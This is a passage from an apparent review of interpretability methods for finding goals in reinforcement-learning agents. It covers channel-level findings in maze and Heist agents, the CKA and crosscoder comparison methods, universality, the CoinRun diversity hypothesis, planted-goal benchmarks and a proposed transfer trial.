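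Delfosse and colleagues had found the same reliance in 2024 in a different kind of network, so the flaw recurs across architectures, which is arguably better evidence of transfer than the number of modules. Soligo and colleagues tested only small, fully connected networks with symbolic inputs, and their results leave open whether the procedure would work on an agent that takes images as input or has a memory.

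### When the cheese channels did not reappear

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town studied an agent in another game, Heist, using the approach that Mini and colleagues had used on the maze-solving mouse. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of the thesis, describes a network with five convolutional layers instead of the mouse's fifteen.

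The maze network had channels that tracked cheese, but the Heist network used the same channels for all four objects, at different levels of activity. The author put each object in turn at the same place in a T-shaped maze and recorded each channel's average activity as the agent walked towards it. The traces for different objects had an average correlation of 0.96 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.93 in the fifth. Sparse autoencoders trained on these layers didn't find separate features for the objects either.

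Steering also worked differently. In a maze with four arms and no locks, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time without steering. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fifth convolutional layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. Adding a vector for a particular object, as Mini and colleagues had done with cheese, was far less effective.

The large additions pushed the activations outside their usual range, so the best causal evidence comes from a less extreme edit. When the author set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze, the agent went to the fourth in every trial. It still avoided the edited arms after the objects were shuffled, whatever those arms contained. The edit therefore seems to act on places worth visiting rather than on kinds of object.

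Editing channels and watching where the agent goes worked in both games, but the finding of dedicated channels did not transfer. The thesis suggests that networks with several goals may represent them differently from networks with one. That is plausible, but the two networks also differ in depth, training and game. A cleaner test would train the same architecture twice, once on levels with one object and once on levels with four.

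Channel-level findings may not hold even throughout one training run. Most of the Heist results come from a single saved version of the agent. The broad pattern persisted in other versions, but the roles of particular channels drifted. Anyone monitoring an agent through a list of channels would have to recheck the list after further training.

### Matching parts when neurons have no shared order

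The order of channels in a layer is arbitrary, so channel 55 in one network has no special relation to channel 55 in another. Researchers need some way to match the parts of two networks before they can claim that a structure recurred.

The simplest way is to run both networks on the same observations and correlate their activity. If neuron $i$ in one network has activation $a_i(t)$ on observation $t$, and neuron $j$ in the other has $b_j(t)$, the correlation is

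$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t\big(a_i(t)-\bar a_i\big)\big(b_j(t)-\bar b_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\big(a_i(t)-\bar a_i\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t\big(b_j(t)-\bar b_j\big)^2}}.$$

The method then pairs each neuron with the neuron in the other network that it correlates with most strongly. This can miss a match if the networks store the same information along different directions. For example, if one network has one neuron for the battery and one for the mat, and the other has neurons for their sum and difference, no pair will match well.

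Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing whole layers. It uses two tables of activations, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each observation and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. It is 0 if no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other.

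A high score doesn't mean that two networks do the same thing. Suppose the battery and the mat are each independently to the left or right of a robot. Robots A and B each have one neuron for the battery's side and one for the mat's side, but A's outputs depend only on the battery neuron and B's only on the mat neuron. Robot C has a single neuron, for the battery's side, and goes to the side that neuron indicates.

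A and B have a CKA of 1, yet they go opposite ways whenever the battery and mat are on different sides. A and C always move the same way, but their CKA is only 0.71 because C has no information about the mat. CKA is therefore higher for the pair with different goals than for the pair with the same goal. If the battery always lies on the mat, as in the training layouts, every pair has a CKA of 1.

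Recurrent networks can also differ in how their activity changes over time. Near a given state, a network's update is roughly $h_{t+1}\approx Ah_t+Bu_t$, where $h_t$ is its activity and $u_t$ is its input. Reordering the neurons changes the matrix $A$ but not its eigenvalues, which show how quickly each pattern of activity fades. An agent that remembers a key's colour should have a pattern with an eigenvalue near 1, while an agent that reads the colour from a sign at every step can have an eigenvalue near 0. Their activations may look identical while the sign is visible, so the experimenter would have to hide it to tell the agents apart.

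Researchers can also train one dictionary of features on two networks at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe a tool for this called a crosscoder. For two networks with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, it computes a single list of features

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h_1+W_2h_2+b),\qquad \hat h_k=V_kz+c_k,$$

and learns a separate set of output vectors $V_k$ to rebuild each network's activations. A feature with large output vectors for both networks is a candidate for a shared feature. Unlike the single dictionary that Du and colleagues used to follow one model through training, a crosscoder doesn't need the two networks to use the same directions.

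According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features reappear when researchers retrain it on the same network from a different random seed. Frequent features with clear meanings are more stable than rare ones. A feature that seems unique to one agent may therefore come from the autoencoder's training run rather than from the agent. Goals that matter only in unusual situations may be especially easy to miss, because their features would be rare.

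None of these comparisons shows what a part does. For goals, it is more useful to match parts by the effects of changing them. Soligo and colleagues' published results make this possible for two "go to key" networks. The table gives the share of moves that were left or right after each edit.

| Edit | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 50% |
| Left-right module saturated | 3% | 28% |
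| Up-down module saturated | 98% | 95% |
| Left-right module negated | 99% | 18% |
| Up-down module negated | 1% | 22% |

Disabling the left-right module by saturation reduces left-right moves in both networks, which gives a clear match. But negating either module in the weakly penalised network reduces left-right moves, so both modules look like the other network's up-down module. Using negation alone would have led to a wrong match, so a convincing match should hold under more than one kind of edit.

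Even then, parts with the same effect may work differently. For example, disabling a mat detector in one robot and a steering mechanism in another could stop both robots from reaching mats. An experimenter who knew how each part encoded position could distinguish the two parts by copying in activations that represent a new mat position.

### What recurs across language models

The evidence on recurrence is stronger for language models, partly because researchers can download many versions of the same design. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

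- They perform the same function.
- They appear at similar points in training.
- They occupy similar positions in the network.
- They interact with other parts in similar ways.
- They form similar geometric patterns in the weights or activations.

Trott tested timing and position on attention heads that attend to the previous word or word fragment. He used nine training runs at each of four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured every head at 16 points in training. In all four sizes, a head of this kind tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps. A single curve fitted to the strongest head in every model at each step explained 95% of the variation.

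The heads' positions were less consistent, especially between model sizes. Larger models also developed the heads somewhat earlier and more strongly. Trott measured where the heads attended, which is necessary but not sufficient to establish what they do. These heads are also a favourable case for transfer, because almost any model can predict text better by using the previous word. A preference for cheese over a corner, by contrast, depends much more on the details of training.

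Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of universality. Weak universality is roughly the idea that similar features and circuits recur in different models, while strong universality is the claim that the models' internal representations converge on a shared form. They find support for weak universality across models and tasks. The evidence for strong universality comes mostly from similarity scores such as CKA, and recent studies have found those results fragile. If only weak universality holds, even a complete account of one model may not apply to another.

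The evidence from agents fits the weak version better. Elliott and colleagues trained a mouse in an open grid, and it usually went through the same phases, but the direction its network treated differently varied from run to run. Bush and colleagues could read and edit plans in four Sokoban agents with different architectures, but the best layer and the size of the edit varied. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

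### Does diverse training make features readable?

If training conditions determine which structures form, they might also predict where interpretability methods will work. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) proposes the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that people will usually be able to interpret an agent's features at a given level of abstraction, such as whole objects, if its training varied enough at that level, but not otherwise. An agent trained on thousands of game levels has to recognise the objects in them, because it can't simply memorise the levels as it could if there were only a few.

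The idea came from an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels and a coin at the end of each. Researchers measured how different parts of the image affected the agent's prediction of success. They found features for coins, enemies, buzzsaws and walls in the third of five convolutional layers, while features in the other layers were much harder to interpret. Only the layout of the game levels was random, so objects were the level of abstraction at which training was diverse.

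The team checked one interpretation by editing the weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The edited agent failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. When the team instead made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the unedited agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them, so the edited agent must have had another way to detect them. The hand search in the cheese mazes was incomplete in the same way.

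To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's eight features were interpretable, without being told the number of levels. These are the averages of the published scores:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
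| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but individual judgements are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess that an agent had trained on few levels, because its predictions rose so smoothly. The team stopped collecting judgements once the trend seemed clear, and it calls the hypothesis "highly unproven".

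Readable features also don't show which goal an agent has. The features in CoinRun included both coins and long left-facing walls. Langosco and colleagues later found, in a slightly different version of the game, that agents ran past a moved coin and might have been heading for such a wall. Training on thousands of layouts had made the objects recognisable, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Telling the possible goals apart would require training levels that vary the coin's position.

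No later study seems to have repeated this test directly in reinforcement learning. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses a related question in navigation agents and reports that their representations kept developing while their behaviour stayed the same. The Heist agent trained on unlimited levels, and some channels in its first layer detected particular objects. But objects shared channels in later layers, so an analyst looking for one channel per object would have found the network hard to interpret despite its diverse training.

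The hypothesis also affects how to judge comparisons between architectures. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied five kinds of CoinRun agent, including a transformer, but trained each on only ten levels, a tenth of the smallest set in the 2020 experiment. Training on so few levels may have done little to encourage general features.

### Networks with known answers

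When a method finds no modules or goal-like structures in an ordinary agent, the agent may have none or the method may have missed them. This ambiguity doesn't arise in networks whose structure is already known. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that researchers can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, or train a conventional network so that its internal variables follow a chosen explanation. Other benchmarks test one stage at a time, such as decomposing a network or describing its parts.

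Researchers know exactly how a compiled network works, but such networks may be unusually easy to analyze. Networks that learn a rule through training are more realistic, though researchers know less about their mechanisms. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses trained networks. It samples a decision tree, such as "if the first field is high, check the third", and fine-tunes a model to follow it. An auditing agent sees the model's answers to a limited number of questions and must predict its answers to new ones. Some auditors also get the output of an interpretability tool on the same questions.

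This design tests whether a tool adds anything to what an auditor could learn from behaviour alone, and whether it picks out the fields that affect the decision. But knowing the tree doesn't show how the model computes its answers, since a network can reproduce them without checking the branches in order. *Pando* presents its negative results as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits, on the grounds that a method which does poorly on planted rules will probably fail on a natural model.

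Other benchmarks cover narrower questions. SAEBench, released in 2025, scores sparse autoencoders on language models. Barez and colleagues report that a better balance between accurate reconstruction and few active features doesn't reliably improve results in practice. Snikkers and colleagues studied Turing machines with known algorithms that no neural network had to learn.

Reinforcement learning appears to have no equivalent benchmark of agents with planted goals. Choosing a reward wouldn't be enough to plant a goal, because an agent rewarded for reaching batteries may learn to seek mats instead. The benchmark's designers would have to vary the batteries and mats separately and confirm the agent's goal in new layouts. They could also use gradient routing to put two goals in known parts of a network, as Cloud and colleagues did with the diamond and the ghost. That would test whether a method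 can find goals in separate parts of a network, but not whether ordinary training separates them.

### What each method needs

The table compares the main families of methods. "Retraining" means training the agent itself again, rather than training a probe or a dictionary on its activations.

| Method | Access needed | What people supply | Retraining | Tested on | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
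| Connection-cost training | The training process | Penalty strength | Yes | Small fully connected policies | Soligo and colleagues saw axis modules in three grid tasks; Pong needed retuning and gave one module |
| Community detection | Weights, often activations | Names for modules | No | Grid policies, image classifiers, language models | Algorithms run on many networks; little evidence that the same modules recur |
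| Ablation and weight masks | Weights or activations | Behaviours to measure | No | Grid and underwater agents, image classifiers, language models | Methods carry over; some agents have separate modules and others share most weights |
| Parameter decomposition | Weights and gradients | Names for components | No | Toy networks, small language models | Recovers known functions in several toy networks; no tests on policies |
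| Susceptibilities | Weights and many simulated episodes | Network parts, groups of starting states | No | One convolutional policy design, language models | Favoured directions vary between agents; induction heads stand out in four language-model runs |
| Probes and activation edits | Activations | Labelled concepts | No | Convolutional and recurrent policies, language models | Bush and colleagues found plans in four Sokoban designs; Mini PacMan needed a new concept |
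| Sparse autoencoders | Activations | Names for features | No | Game-playing agents, robot policies, language models | Method carries over; many features change when the autoencoder is retrained |
| Behaviour-only methods | Actions, and control of the environment | Candidate goals or relevant variables | No | Mostly small grids and random environments | Tests work on any architecture; the goal must be inferred afresh for each agent |

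The need for human labels is the main obstacle to transferring probes. Arghal and colleagues could label a language model's grid automatically because they had generated it, and the Sokoban team could label plans by letting each episode finish. Such labels may not be available for an agent in an unfamiliar environment. Methods that find parts without labels still require someone to work out afterwards what the parts mean.

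### An illustrative trial

The studies behind this table rarely separate the agents used to develop a method from those used to evaluate it. A fair test would choose all of a method's settings on one group of agents and score it on another. The following design is an example that nobody appears to have run.

The trial uses four environments (a key grid, a cheese maze, Sokoban and a platform game) and three architectures (fully connected, convolutional and recurrent), with ten trained agents for each of the twelve combinations of environment and architecture. Each environment has two objects that could become the agent's goal. In some training runs the objects always appear together, and in others they appear apart, so that only one predicts reward. The organisers test every agent's behaviour with the objects apart and keep the results secret.

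Teams may tune their methods on two environments and two architectures, which make four pairs. They then fix everything: penalties, dictionary sizes, the rule for choosing a layer and the threshold for reporting a module. The other eight pairs test different kinds of transfer:

- Two combine a familiar environment with a new architecture.
- Four combine a new environment with a familiar architecture.
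- Two are new in both respects.

For each agent, a team has to predict which of the two objects the agent will seek when they are apart, and what will change when the organisers disable each reported part. The second prediction can be scored with three criteria that Barez and colleagues recommend for features. Disabling the part should remove the behaviour (necessity), activating it should produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and other behaviours should stay the same (specificity).

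Each team also receives untrained networks and trained networks with shuffled weights as controls, without being told which they are. If a method reports equally convincing goals in these networks, it is responding to the architecture or to chance. In the trained agents, the organisers also disable random groups of neurons, each the same size as a reported part, for comparison. A separate team sees only behaviour in the familiar layouts, as in *Pando*, to show how much the other teams gain from access to the networks.

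Ten agents per pair would be enough to detect only large effects. A team guessing between two equally likely objects would be right about at least eight of the ten agents 5.5% of the time, and about at least nine 1.1% of the time. Detecting smaller effects would require pooling results across pairs, with separate totals for new environments and new architectures.

The organisers should score separately whether findings transfer. If a method reports a battery-seeking part in one agent, they would look for a part with the same intervention effects in the other nine and publish how many have one. A method could score well on prediction and badly on transfer of findings if each agent reached the same goal in a different way. Such a method would still be useful for inspecting agents if the inspector reran it on each one.

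Computing time would limit which methods could take part. Elliott and colleagues report 17 hours per measurement for their small mouse. At that rate, calculating susceptibilities once for all 120 agents would take about 2,040 hours on a graphics card, and the larger environments would take longer. The organisers could let slow methods enter with fewer agents, as long as they chose those agents at random before anyone had seen a result.
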